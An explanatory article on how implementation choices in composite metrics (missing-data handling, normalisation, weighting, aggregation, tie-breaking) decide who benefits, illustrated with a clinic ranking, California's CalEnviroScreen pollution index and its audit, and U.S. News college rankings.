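# Hidden value choices when AI systems implement human-specified metrics

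## What a metric leaves the implementer to decide

A hidden value choice is a decision about who gains and who loses that someone makes while settling a technical detail. Such choices arise when people give a specification, a statement of what they want a system to measure, rank or decide, and somebody else builds the system. A state agency might ask for a score that finds its most polluted neighbourhoods, or a lender for a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The specification almost never covers everything a working procedure needs. The decisions it leaves open are implementation choices, such as what to do with missing data, how to put different units on one scale, and which of two equal candidates comes first. Statisticians and programmers have always made these choices. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by writing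 and running code, now make many of them too.

Many implementation choices, such as variable names, affect nobody, and telling them apart from value choices requires a test. But even a very small ranking task contains several choices that change who comes first.

### Four clinics

Suppose a regional health authority asks an AI agent to rank its clinics, giving equal weight to patient satisfaction and survival. The authority will award grants from the top of the list down until the money runs out. Satisfaction is the percentage of patients who say they were satisfied, and survival is the percentage still alive a year after treatment.

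| Clinic | Satisfaction | Survival | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| B | 70 | 98 | 84 |
| C | missing | 97 | ? |
| D | 60 | 90 | 75 |

The agent needs a composite score, a single number that combines several indicators. The obvious candidate is a plain average, which ranks A above B and B above D. C has no satisfaction figure, and the authority's request doesn't cover that case.

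### The missing figure

The agent has at least four defensible ways to go on, and C finishes in a different place under each.

| Treatment of C | Satisfaction used | C's score | C's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only the available figure | none | 97 | 1st |
| Fill in the mean of the other clinics | 73.3 | 85.2 | 2nd |
| Fill in the lowest observed value | 60 | 78.5 | 3rd |
| Fill in zero | 0 | 48.5 | 4th |

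Statisticians use the word imputation for filling in a missing value with an estimate or a fixed number. Averaging only the available figure gives C the same score as guessing a satisfaction of 97, which no clinic in the table reached, even though this method doesn't explicitly fill in a value. C should rank first only if its true satisfaction is above 85, and ahead of B only if it is above 71. The mean of 73.3 is just above the level needed to beat B.

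An agent may not notice that it has made a choice, because the software has a default, and defaults differ between tools. In pandas, a widely used Python library for working with tables, the averaging function skips missing values unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so C comes first. In R, a programming language for statistics, the averaging function keeps missing values by default, so the average for C is itself missing. R's sorting function puts missing values at the end, so C comes last.

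Which treatment is reasonable depends on why the figure is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following a framework by Donald Rubin, and Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, illustrate them with examples from medicine:

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the characteristics of the case, recorded or unrecorded. A laboratory drops a blood sample.
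- Data are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the records do show. Doctors order a test less often for older patients, and the records give every patient's age.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything in the records. Richer people are less willing to report their income.

The phrase "missing at random" is confusing because it covers data with a clear pattern of gaps. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* describes researchers who avoid sound methods because they misread the phrase.

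Clinic C could fall under any of the three. If its survey forms were lost in the post, the average of the other clinics is a fair guess. If small clinics seldom run surveys, the average of other small clinics would be better. If C ran the survey and withheld the result because it disliked it, a low figure is the most plausible. The agent cannot tell from the table which explanation is true. As Austin and colleagues point out, no test can distinguish data missing at random from data missing not at random, so the analyst has to judge from knowledge of the setting. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, makes the same point and adds that most imputation methods assume that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself.

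How the agent handles missing surveys also affects what clinics do next year. Every clinic with complete data has lower satisfaction than survival, so if the agent averages only the available figures, each can raise its score by withholding its survey. D's score would rise from 75 to 90. Filling in the mean does not remove this incentive. With C out of the comparison, D could hide its 60, receive the average of A and B, and pass B by scoring 85. Filling in the lowest observed value removes D's reason to hide anything, but it treats a clinic whose forms got lost as if it were the worst in the region. An authority could reasonably prefer either error, and there seems to be little reason for the agent to make that choice for it.

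More careful statistical methods help with part of the problem. Austin and colleagues explain that filling in a mean makes the data look less varied than they are and ignores relations between variables, and that using any single filled-in value treats it as if it were known. Multiple imputation avoids this by drawing many plausible values for each missing one, repeating the analysis with each and pooling the results. With a larger set of clinics, it could show how often C would rank high enough for a grant. The authority would still have to decide what to do with a clinic that qualifies in, say, 60% of the runs. Standard versions of the method also do not account for a clinic hiding a bad result.

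### Putting the indicators on one scale

With C set aside for now, a plain average of survival and satisfaction treats one more survivor per hundred patients as worth exactly one more satisfied patient per hundred. Few people would accept that trade if asked directly, but the average looks harmless because both measures are percentages. Satisfaction also dominates the result because it varies by 30 points, while survival varies by only 8.

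The usual remedy is to normalise indicators with different units or spreads, putting them on a common scale before combining them. Three methods are common. In each formula, x is a clinic's figure on one indicator.

- Min-max scaling: (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value). The worst clinic gets 0 and the best gets 1.
- Z-score: (x − mean) / standard deviation. The result shows how far a clinic lies from the average, measured in typical deviations.
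- Percentile rank: the number of clinics below x, divided by the number of other clinics. Only the order matters.

Each scaling method has a known weakness. The OECD handbook notes that a single extreme value can distort min-max scaling, that extreme values have more influence on a score built from z-scores, and that ranks discard the size of the differences.

With min-max scaling, A gets 1 for satisfaction and 0.25 for survival, an average of 0.625. B gets 0.333 and 1, an average of 0.667, so B now leads. Adding a fifth clinic, E, with 80% satisfaction and 88% survival, changes the leader again.

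| Method | A without E | B without E | A with E | B with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 91 | 84 | 91 | 84 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.667 |
| Z-scores | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Percentile ranks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Adding E reverses the order of A and B, although their own figures haven't changed and E ranks below both under all three methods of normalisation. A leads B by 20 points of satisfaction, and B leads A by 6 points of survival. Without E, min-max scaling makes the 8-point range in survival equal to the 30-point range in satisfaction, so each point of survival counts as 3.75 points of satisfaction. B's lead in survival is then worth 22.5 points of satisfaction, and B wins. E's survival rate of 88% widens the survival range to 10 points. Each point of survival then counts as only 3 points of satisfaction, B's lead is worth 18, and A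 wins. If the authority has money for only one grant, including E moves it from B to A.

An agent can prevent this with fixed goalposts, a lowest and highest value that stay the same whichever clinics are in the table. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed goalposts, or values pooled over several years, for scores meant to be compared over time. Someone still has to choose the goalposts. Setting them at 0 and 100 for both indicators reproduces the plain average, and A wins. If the agent reasons that no acceptable clinic falls below 80% survival and sets the lower survival goalpost at 80, each point of survival is worth five points of satisfaction, and B wins by 0.80 to 0.75.

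### What "equally weighted" settles

The authority specified nominal weights, the ones written in the formula, which can differ a good deal from each indicator's influence on the result. Across A, B, D and E, the plain average has a squared correlation of 0.89 with satisfaction and 0.04 with survival. (A squared correlation of 1 would mean that the indicator alone determines the score, and 0 that the two have no linear relation.) Four clinics are too few to support a statistical conclusion, but the pattern is general.

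*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally and gives each a weight of one third. If the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. The dean can fix this by standardising the indicators (converting them to z-scores). But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the score, against 0.23 for publications, even though the weights are still equal.

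The same paper proposes a general measure of an indicator's influence: the share of the variance in the composite score that would disappear, on average, if one could hold that indicator fixed. In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but about 9% of the total influence by this measure. Adjusting the weights often fails to close such gaps. The paper tried to find weights that would give the indicators their intended importance in five indices, and in four of them at least one weight would have had to be negative.

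So an agent that gives survival and satisfaction a weight of 0.5 each has followed the request exactly, but may still have produced a ranking that mostly reflects satisfaction. It could instead choose a scale on which both indicators influence the score equally, or ask how much satisfaction the authority would give up for one more survivor per hundred patients. The OECD handbook describes weights as "essentially value judgements", however an analyst arrives at them, and warns that equal weights can hide the lack of any agreed basis for choosing. Weights can also change without anyone deciding to change them. If the satisfaction data come in two columns, one for staff and one for waiting times, and the agent weights every column equally, satisfaction makes up two thirds of the total weight.

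The implementer next chooses an aggregation rule, which turns the weighted indicators into one number. An arithmetic mean adds them, so losing a point on one indicator lowers the result by the same amount however low that indicator already is, and strength elsewhere can always make up for it. A geometric mean multiplies them; with two equally weighted indicators, it is the square root of their product. Strength can still offset weakness, but as the weak indicator falls, each further loss takes a larger gain elsewhere to offset. da Silva Vieira and colleagues illustrate the difference with two countries on a scale from 0 to 1. One scores 0.5 on both indicators, and the other scores 1 and 0. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0.5 for the first country and 0 for the second.

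B and E show a milder version of this. Both have an arithmetic mean of 84 on the raw figures, but E's geometric mean is higher, at 83.9 against B's 82.8, because E's results are more even. Whether to reward evenness is a question about health care, and people could answer it either way. A patient might well prefer B's 98% survival and put up with the wait.

Choices also interact. Min-max scaling gives the worst clinic on each indicator a zero, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. With both methods, D and E each score zero overall, D because it has the lowest satisfaction and E because it has the lowest survival, although 88% of E's patients survived.

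Da Silva Vieira and colleagues used 17 methods to rank ten invented countries on five indicators. Thirteen of the other 16 methods gave rankings close to the arithmetic mean's, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. Most of the differences in rank came from two countries designed to have very uneven results and from methods that take their weights from the data. The country with the worst environmental figures finished anywhere from first to last, depending on the method. At least in a small example like this, many choices are interchangeable if the aim is a general picture of who is doing well, but they can still matter to a clinic close to a funding cutoff.

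### The last grant

Suppose the authority uses plain averages after all and can afford two grants. Clinic A gets one. B and E are tied at 84, so the tie-breaking rule determines which of them gets the other.

Nobody specified a tie-breaking rule, but the code will apply one anyway. When scores are equal, the pandas function that picks a table's top rows keeps the row that appears first by default, and R leaves tied rows in their original order. Clinic B therefore gets the second grant if the file lists clinics alphabetically, but clinic E gets it if someone earlier sorted the file by satisfaction, highest first. The authority might have wanted the clinic with better survival, a lottery, or half a grant each. The pandas function can also return all tied rows, which would reveal the tie by giving the authority three names for two grants. Developers of predictive models face another kind of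 tie, called model multiplicity, when several equally accurate models decide individual cases differently.

### When an agent writes the code

These difficulties are not new. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2020), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, find subjective judgement in every step of building an index. They argue that the values behind a number become harder to see as it moves from the analyst towards the decision-maker. Their main example is the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries in 2019 by how well prepared they were for epidemics. It combined answers to 140 questions, but in February 2020 President Trump cited the United States' first-place ranking.

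Delegating the work to an agent can make these choices harder to notice. An analyst who builds the clinic ranking by hand comes across the empty cell, has to decide what to do about it, and may well call the authority. An agent can write the whole program at once, and the person who asked for the ranking may read only the result. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined code that language models had written for 180 deliberately ambiguous programming tasks. Every program contained at least two assumptions that the request had not stated, with an average of 3.8, and only inspecting the code revealed them. Such code can run and pass its tests while doing something the person did not intend, though the study cannot tell us how often ordinary requests lead to unstated assumptions, because its tasks were ambiguous by design.

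Errors in data analysis can also go unnoticed. *Fail Loudly* (2026), a paper on AI agents that analyse data, describes an agent that lost a year of data when it merged two tables. The merge kept only the entries that appeared in both, and it finished without an error message. If the health authority stored satisfaction and survival in separate files, the same kind of merge would remove C from the ranking.

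## Scaling and combining indicators: California's pollution index

California uses an index built much like the clinic ranking to decide where billions of dollars go. CalEnviroScreen scores the state's census tracts, areas of about 2,500 to 8,000 residents, by how much pollution they have and how vulnerable their residents are to it. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), part of the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), launched it in 2013 and released version 5.0 in July 2026. Tracts that score high enough become "disadvantaged communities", for which state law reserves at least 25% of the money California raises by auctioning greenhouse gas permits.

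The legislature's specification, Senate Bill 535 (2012), required CalEPA to identify disadvantaged communities using "geographic, socioeconomic, public health, and environmental hazard criteria". According to CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026), the law neither defines the term nor specifies how many communities should qualify. CalEPA chose to use CalEnviroScreen and designate the top 25% of tracts. It supports that cut-off with statewide measures of hardship, ranging from the 15.3% of adults without a high school diploma to the 34.8% of residents who are poor or nearly poor. It also argues that a much larger group would spread the money too thinly.

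### From 23 indicators to one score

*CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026), the technical documentation for California's pollution index, works through the calculation for a census tract in Parlier, a town near Fresno. The index has 23 indicators in four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples | Parlier's average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 8 | ozone, pesticides, traffic | 64.57 |
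| Environmental effects | 6 | cleanup sites, impaired waters | 40.96 |
| Sensitive populations | 4 | asthma, low birthweight | 88.54 |
| Socioeconomic factors | 5 | poverty, unemployment | 81.27 |

The score takes five steps:

1. Convert each indicator to a percentile rank among the state's tracts.
2. Average the percentiles within each component.
3. Combine the components in pairs. Pollution burden is the average of exposures and environmental effects, with environmental effects at half weight: (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) / 1.5 = 56.70. Population characteristics is the plain average of the other two components, 84.91.
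4. Divide each result by the highest value in the state and multiply by 10, which gives 6.88 and 8.78.
5. Multiply the two. Parlier scores 60.41, which puts it in the top 5% of the state.

OEHHA gives environmental effects half weight because it judges that a nearby contaminated site adds less to the burden than pollution people are likely to breathe or drink.

The formula treats an absent hazard differently from missing data. A tract with no hazardous waste sites gets a zero for that indicator. If the data are missing, the tract gets no score for the indicator and the formula averages the others, the same treatment that put clinic C in first place. In an audit of version 4.0, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) found that 4.7% of the tracts with a score had at least one missing value.

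CalEPA handles two larger gaps outside the formula. Federally recognised tribes are exempt from reporting much of the data to the state, so the agency designates all land under their control. Another 73 tracts, including some ports, airports and industrial areas, have no overall score because they have too few residents for reliable population data. CalEPA designates the nine whose pollution burden is in the state's top 5%.

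### Why percentiles, and why multiply?

August and colleagues give several practical reasons for using percentiles. Percentiles are easy to explain, suit indicators with very different distributions, and don't require confidence in the exact size of the differences between tracts. Another of their reasons concerns which tracts should score high. OEHHA wants to find places with high readings on many indicators, and a method that kept the size of differences could lift tracts with a few extreme readings.

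Huynh and colleagues consider percentiles a poor fit for the data. For the median indicator, the 60th and 80th percentiles are 0.6 standard deviations apart, while the 80th and 99th are 2.6 apart. These two gaps are nearly equal on the percentile scale, so a tract with extreme air pollution scores only slightly higher on that indicator than one with fairly bad air. The audit describes this as an error, which it is if the index should measure how severe each problem is. It is less clearly an error if the index should measure how many problems a tract has at once. The legislature did not say which it wanted.

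OEHHA multiplies a tract's pollution score by its population score because poverty and poor health can make pollution more harmful. August and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2016), who found that among postmenopausal women, the association between long-term exposure to fine particles and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. Such findings support giving pollution more weight where people are more vulnerable, but they don't establish that doubling a tract's population score should double the effect of its pollution score.

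Multiplying two scores ranks tracts in the same order as taking their geometric mean, so a tract with two similar scores ranks above one with the same average but a wider gap between its scores. Two examples from the audit show how much this can matter at the cut-off.

| Tract | Pollution burden | Population characteristics | Product | Average | Designated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pollution | 9.2 | 4.3 | 39.56 | 6.75 | no |
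| Moderate on both | 6.5 | 6.1 | 39.65 | 6.30 | yes |

With an average in place of the product, the heavily polluted tract would rank above the other one.

Rescaling both halves of the score to a maximum of 10 cannot equalize their influence on the ranking, although the technical documentation also states that it makes them contribute equally. The formula multiplies the two halves, so dividing either one by a constant changes every tract's score by the same factor and leaves the order as it was. Each half's influence depends on how much it varies from tract to tract, relative to its own size.

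Huynh and colleagues measured how well single indicators predict designation. In a pair of tracts where only one is designated, education levels alone would correctly identify it 91% of the time. Pesticide use would do so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. How strongly an indicator correlates with the others explained nearly all of the variation in predictive power. Education correlates with many of them, so it has far more influence than its nominal weight suggests, like the correlated indicators in the dean's ranking of professors.

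### Eight versions of one index

To test how far such choices matter, Huynh and colleagues first rebuilt version 4.0 from its public documentation. Their copy reproduced every designation among the 8,035 tracts and matched the scores to eight decimal places. They then varied three things:

- **Normalisation:** percentiles or z-scores.
- **Aggregation:** multiplying the two halves or averaging them.
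- **Health measures:** the existing three, or those plus survey estimates of asthma, heart disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), kidney disease and cancer.

Running every combination gives eight versions, which makes the audit a small multiverse analysis. Across them, 16.1% of all tracts (about 1,290) could change designation, in a system that designates only about 2,000.

Replacing percentiles with z-scores, and changing nothing else, altered the designation of 5.3% of tracts, or about 430. The index always selects the top quarter, so each tract that enters displaces another. A programmer or AI agent who made this switch as a routine improvement would have removed the designation from roughly 210 tracts and given it to as many others.

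Tracts' ranks are least stable at the 75th percentile, the cut-off for funding. The audit predicts that a tract's rank there can vary by 44 percentile ranks between versions of the index, compared with 18 at the 95th percentile. So the index identifies the worst-off tracts fairly reliably, but it is much less reliable at separating those that just qualify from those that just miss.

The 16.1% figure depends on which alternatives count as reasonable. Someone persuaded by OEHHA's case for multiplication would exclude four of the eight versions, and fewer tracts would then change designation. But the audit tried only a few alternatives, and Huynh and colleagues think their figure is probably too low. In a separate test, replacing most of the socioeconomic data with figures for smaller areas changed another 1.9% of designations.

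The researchers estimated how much funding designation brings by comparing tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it, using version 3.0 scores and state climate funding from 2017 to 2021. The two groups should differ little except in designation, so designation probably explains a jump in funding at the cut-off. They found an increase of 104% (95% confidence interval: 62% to 145%). For the 2,007 designated tracts, that amounts to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million each. The published version of the audit, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), reports the same estimates.

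The estimate also required implementation choices. Some funding records named only a legislative district, and the researchers assigned the earmarked part of that money to the eligible tracts within it, which could account for some of the jump. Applying the result to all designated tracts assumes that designation helps the highest-scoring tracts as much as those near the cut-off. The true effect could also be larger, because the data leave out private funders who use the index. Other statistical methods gave estimates with overlapping confidence intervals, so it is fairly safe to say that designation brings in a lot of money.

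### Which communities gain and lose

Huynh and colleagues argue that every subjective decision in such a model is implicitly a value judgement, because it benefits some groups at the expense of others. For example, version 4.0 used asthma, cardiovascular disease and low birthweight as its health indicators. Adding cancer and chronic kidney disease would make sense, since pollution is also relevant to both, but it would cause tracts with large Black populations to lose their designation.

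Low birthweight disproportionately affects Black infants. Cancer also disproportionately affects Black residents, but to a lesser extent. Because the component averages its indicators, adding cancer reduces the weight of low birthweight, the indicator on which tracts with many Black residents have the highest scores relative to other tracts. The average for these tracts therefore falls relative to the rest.

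Version 5.0 has since added diabetes as a fourth health indicator, at the request of community groups. This cuts the weight of low birthweight within its component from a third to a quarter. The arithmetic that concerned Huynh and colleagues applies here too, although whether Black neighbourhoods lose out depends on how diabetes is distributed across the state.

The choice of data for a single indicator can also favour one group over another. The index measures asthma by emergency room visits, which misses people who have breathing problems but seldom go to an emergency room. It also misses people with other respiratory illnesses who come from countries where asthma is less common. When the researchers used survey data on COPD to represent respiratory health, more tracts with at least 30% foreign-born residents gained designation.

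They also built an alternative model that combined z-scores, averaging and the wider set of health measures. It designated more tracts with many people of colour living in poverty, but fewer tracts with large populations of people of colour overall. Either outcome could be called environmental justice, and a general commitment to helping disadvantaged communities doesn't settle which is better.

When reasonable people can disagree about so many settings, someone could choose them to get a particular result. Huynh and colleagues tested this by using an algorithm to search for versions of the index that favoured or harmed a political party. The algorithm could change the normalisation, the aggregation, the health measures and the weight of each indicator. For the party with fewer tracts in its legislative districts, it could raise the number of designated tracts by 39% or lower it by 34%.

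The paper does not allege that anyone has done this. The test also gives a manipulator more freedom than they would probably have in practice, because it lets the weights range from 0.1 to 0.9, and OEHHA would have to publish and defend any strange ones. August and colleagues similarly acknowledge the worry about manipulation and reply that public input, transparent methods and reproducible results help to prevent misuse. Publication would probably expose a lopsided set of weights, but it would do less to stop someone who chose between two standard methods after seeing which party each one favoured, because either choice would look respectable in a technical report.

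### Honouring several models at once

Huynh and colleagues propose designating every tract that qualifies under any of several models. A tract that qualifies under one reasonable model would then keep its funding even if another model excluded it, and communities would compete less directly for designation. CalEPA had already done something similar in 2022, when it designated the top tracts in version 4.0 and kept those it had designated under the previous version.

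| Models honoured | Reduction in sensitivity | Tracts still sensitive, from 16.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Versions 3.0 and 4.0 | 40.7% | about 9.5% |
| Both versions and the researchers' alternative | 71.0% | about 4.7% |

Adding the third model would increase the number of designated tracts by 10%. The share of auction money reserved for these tracts would stay the same, so each would get less on average. Huynh and colleagues think this tradeoff could be worthwhile but leave open whether it is. They also suggest averaging several models, funding tracts in tiers, or holding a lottery weighted by scores and uncertainty. Tiers would soften the cut-off, so a tract that fell from the 76th percentile to the 74th would lose only part of its funding.

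It matters which models the state honours. Two successive versions of CalEnviroScreen differ in their data and some of their indicators, but both use percentiles and multiplication. Honouring both protects communities from abrupt changes between updates. It does much less for the heavily polluted tract in the earlier example, which loses because of the multiplication. The researchers' alternative model would help such tracts because it changes the formula, but someone has to decide to include this model and not others.

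### Chinatown and the Tenderloin in version 5.0

OEHHA published a draft of version 5.0 in January 2026. That April, Local News Matters' *Bay Area groups push back on California map that determines disadvantaged communities* (2026) reported that more than 100 Bay Area groups had objected that the draft understated their communities' needs. OEHHA rechecked its data and found mistakes, which it describes in *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026). The draft had accidentally left out part of the state's diesel emissions, including those from construction equipment, the main source of diesel pollution in one Hunters Point tract in San Francisco. A wrong address had also removed a large producer of hazardous waste from the same tract. OEHHA corrected these and other data statewide.

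Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25% in the draft but not in the final version, released in July. CalMatters (2026) reported the reaction. Malcolm Yeung, who runs the Chinatown Community Development Center, said the new version made communities like Chinatown "non-competitive" for funding despite their very dense population. Eddie Ahn of the policy group Brightline Defense called the result a "total failure of environmental science". Critics said neighbourhoods now looked less polluted even though their environment had not improved.

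Amy Gilson, OEHHA's spokesperson, replied that the corrections had produced "very minor changes" in the indicator scores of some Bay Area tracts and had only slightly affected the region's share of the top 25%. This is compatible with what the critics described. A tract at the cut-off can lose its designation because of a very small change, even one in other tracts' data. If a correction adds diesel emissions to tracts elsewhere in California, those tracts can overtake one in Chinatown whose air has not changed, just as adding clinic E reversed the order of A and B. Bay Area Metro's *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis* also notes that small changes in how an indicator is defined can move borderline tracts across the threshold.

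The critics' deeper complaint is about what the index leaves out. Benjamin Huynh, the audit's lead author, told CalMatters that San Francisco has data on indoor air quality but the state as a whole does not, so the index cannot use the city's data. OEHHA accepts only indicators with statewide data, even where local data are better. It also wants the hazard to be widespread. When community groups asked for an indicator for oil and gas wells, OEHHA (2026) judged that wells were too uncommon across California to have their own, and combined them with other small sources of air pollution. These rules make tracts comparable, but they can also make a serious local problem count for little or nothing.

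OEHHA defends a general statewide model for its "broad applicability, transparency, and fairness". It adds that a lower rank does not mean a community's pollution has gone away, and that changes to the weights or structure need longer study than version 5.0 allowed. It will start work on the next version in 2027. The transparency argument is strong, since Huynh and colleagues could rebuild the index only because the state publishes its data and methods. The fairness argument is weaker, because each of the eight versions in the audit applies the same rules to every tract, yet the versions select different tracts.

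Some of the falling scores reflect changes in who lives in a tract. The population of the Hunters Point tract has doubled since version 4.0, and OEHHA thinks that wealthier people moving into new housing probably lowered the tract's vulnerability score. It acknowledges that longer-term residents may have seen no improvement. Across the state, 183 tracts moved by more than 30 percentile points between the two versions. OEHHA has added a notice to its online map for tracts whose scores changed sharply, advising users to look at local data as well.

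CalEPA then had to decide which tracts would count as disadvantaged under the new version. In July it proposed to designate four groups:

- the 2,259 tracts with the highest 25% of overall scores;
- the nine heavily polluted tracts without an overall score;
- 436 more tracts that overlap by at least 25% with tracts that qualified under version 4.0;
- land under the control of federally recognised tribes.

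The 436 carried-over tracts would make the list about 19% longer. If the state divided the reserved money evenly among all listed tracts, each would receive about 16% less than without the carry-over. Brightline asked for an even broader definition, covering the top 35% of tracts, all tracts within half a mile of the top 25%, and those in the top 25% under version 3.0.

CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026) lists 41 written comments on the proposal, including letters from San Francisco's mayor, Bay Area legislators and the Chinatown Community Development Center. CalEPA has since published a map of the communities designated for 2026, which OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* also presents. The carry-over in the July proposal covers only tracts that qualified under the previous version, so it would not help a tract that qualified only in the draft of version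 5.0 or one that kept its designation in 2022 solely because of version 3.0. Such tracts could still receive some of the smaller shares that state law reserves for low-income communities.

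## Missing data in American college rankings

When data for an indicator are missing, CalEnviroScreen leaves the indicator out and averages the rest. Two American colleges have accused U.S. News & World Report, the magazine that publishes the country's best-known college ranking, of treating missing data more harshly, by assuming that a college with no figure has a poor one. Such a rule penalizes colleges for not reporting, because a college that stops sending data can fall in the ranking even if nothing else about it has changed.

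U.S. News gives each college a score from 0 to 100, a weighted sum of indicators such as graduation rates, spending per student and reputation among administrators at other colleges. Until 2023 most of the data came from a questionnaire that colleges filled in voluntarily.

### An assumed SAT score

In about 2005, Sarah Lawrence College in New York stopped using the SAT, the standard admissions test, and told applicants not to send their scores, so it had no average score to report. Its president, Michele Tolela Myers, wrote in *The Cost of Bucking College Rankings* (2007), a Washington Post essay, that the director of data research at U.S. News had told her the magazine would assume an average score one standard deviation, or roughly 200 points, below the average of the college's peer group.

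According to Myers, he believed that colleges that ignore the SAT admit less capable students and should lose points for selectivity. She replied that new students' high school grades and class ranks hadn't changed since the college dropped the test. If she was right, the last SAT average the college reported would probably have been a better estimate than a figure 200 points below that of its peers.

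U.S. News responded the day after the essay appeared. It called the college's decision "unique" and said its handling of the case was "still under consideration", according to the Wikipedia article *Criticism of college and university rankings (2007 United States)*. In June, Sarah Lawrence decided to stop sending the magazine any data. Time's *Much Ado About College Rankings* reported that the college, previously 45th among liberal arts colleges, was among 18 schools left unranked in the edition that came out in August. That edition therefore did not use an assumed score to rank the college.

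Sarah Lawrence later began accepting test scores again from applicants who wished to submit them. Washington Monthly, which publishes a rival ranking, linked the change to the difficulty of resisting the rankings. According to a headline in Sarah Lawrence College's *Archived News 2014-2015*, the new policy allowed the college to return to the U.S. News list. A rule for filling in missing data may therefore have helped change the college's admissions policy.

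Myers also described a broader rule for colleges that stopped sending data. She wrote that U.S. News had indicated at a 2006 meeting of college statisticians that it would place such a college one standard deviation below the mean on every factor for which it could not find a published figure.

### Reed College's missing 52 places

Reed College in Portland, Oregon, stopped returning the questionnaire in 1995 because its president considered the ranking's method "fundamentally flawed". U.S. News kept ranking the college, which fell from the top ten to the bottom quarter within a year, according to the paper *A True Lie about Reed College*. For that paper, three Reed students, Bailee Cruger, Huaying Qiu and Wenxin Du, tried in 2019 to work out where Reed would have ranked if U.S. News had used accurate data.

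The students started with the magazine's figures for 124 liberal arts colleges in the 2009 edition and 172 in the 2019 edition. Where they could, they replaced these with figures from IPEDS, a federal database to which colleges must report by law. U.S. News doesn't disclose every step of its formula, so the students trained two statistical models to predict a college's overall score from its data.

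Many of the indicators are strongly correlated, which makes ordinary regression unstable. One model, an elastic net, deals with this by shrinking coefficients and dropping some indicators. The other, principal component regression, first condenses the indicators into eight uncorrelated combinations, which explained 97% of the variation in scores in each edition. The students tested the models by comparing predicted and actual scores for colleges they had set aside, 25 in the 2009 edition and 32 in the 2019 edition. Both models predicted the same scores for Reed.

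| Edition | Reed's score | Predicted score | 95% prediction interval | Reed's rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 65 | 72 | 66 to 77 | 54th | 37th |
| 2019 | 60 | 77 | 71 to 82 | 90th | 36th |

*Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings* (Lydgate, 2019), an article published by the college, gives the estimated 2019 rank as 38th. That makes the drop 52 places, compared with 54 in the paper.

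The evidence for 2019 is much stronger than for 2009. A 95% interval should miss about one college in 20 by chance, so one miss of one point among 25 colleges in 2009 is unremarkable. In 2019, Reed's score was 11 points below the bottom of its interval, while the scores of the other 31 colleges all fell within theirs.

Spending per student, which has a weight of 10%, first made the students suspicious. U.S. News ranked Reed 169th of 172 on this indicator, tied with Salem College, which spent $30,005 per student. Reed spent $54,567, more than Earlham College, which spent $47,956 and ranked 50th. By the students' calculation, Reed should have been about 30th. If spending follows a bell curve, 30th and 169th place are about three standard deviations apart. Each standard deviation is worth 3.2 points in the students' elastic net, so this indicator could account for roughly 10 of the 17 points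 Reed was missing.

The rule Myers described doesn't obviously explain this. On the same bell curve, a value one standard deviation below the mean would have put Reed at about 145th, although a skewed distribution could put it lower. An assumed value was also unnecessary, because Reed's spending was in a public database. The students concluded that somebody had probably modified Reed's data, but that they could not tell why from their research.

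Lydgate goes further and calls the gap a penalty for refusing to cooperate, but the evidence that it was deliberate is thin. In 2018 he wrote that Robert Morse, the magazine's director of data research, had told a 2014 conference that U.S. News sets some statistics one standard deviation below the mean when a college doesn't fill in the survey. The students could find no other source for this. In his 2019 article, Lydgate wrote that Morse told the conference the magazine used numbers from public databases. Both accounts can be true if the default applied only where no public figure existed, but then Reed's spending should have come from the federal data.

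The students also reported finding no systematic under-ranking of colleges that don't report. This finding is weak because it rests on very few colleges. The only other non-reporting college they identified was Berea College, in the 2009 data, and its scores were close to the predictions. The 2019 data did not show which colleges had failed to report, so the students assumed that Reed was the only one. The study gives good evidence that U.S. News ranked Reed on wrong data in 2019, but it can't establish whether other non-reporting colleges were also under-ranked.

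Two other cases suggest that some colleges ranked lower because their data were missing. St. John's College in Annapolis, Maryland, agreed to take part again in 2014 and rose from 123rd to 56th that year, according to Lydgate. In 2001 an administrator at Hobart and William Smith Colleges failed to send that year's figures. U.S. News used the real figures from the previous year instead, but these understated the colleges' performance, and the colleges dropped from the second tier to the third.

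### Should a ranking assume the worst?

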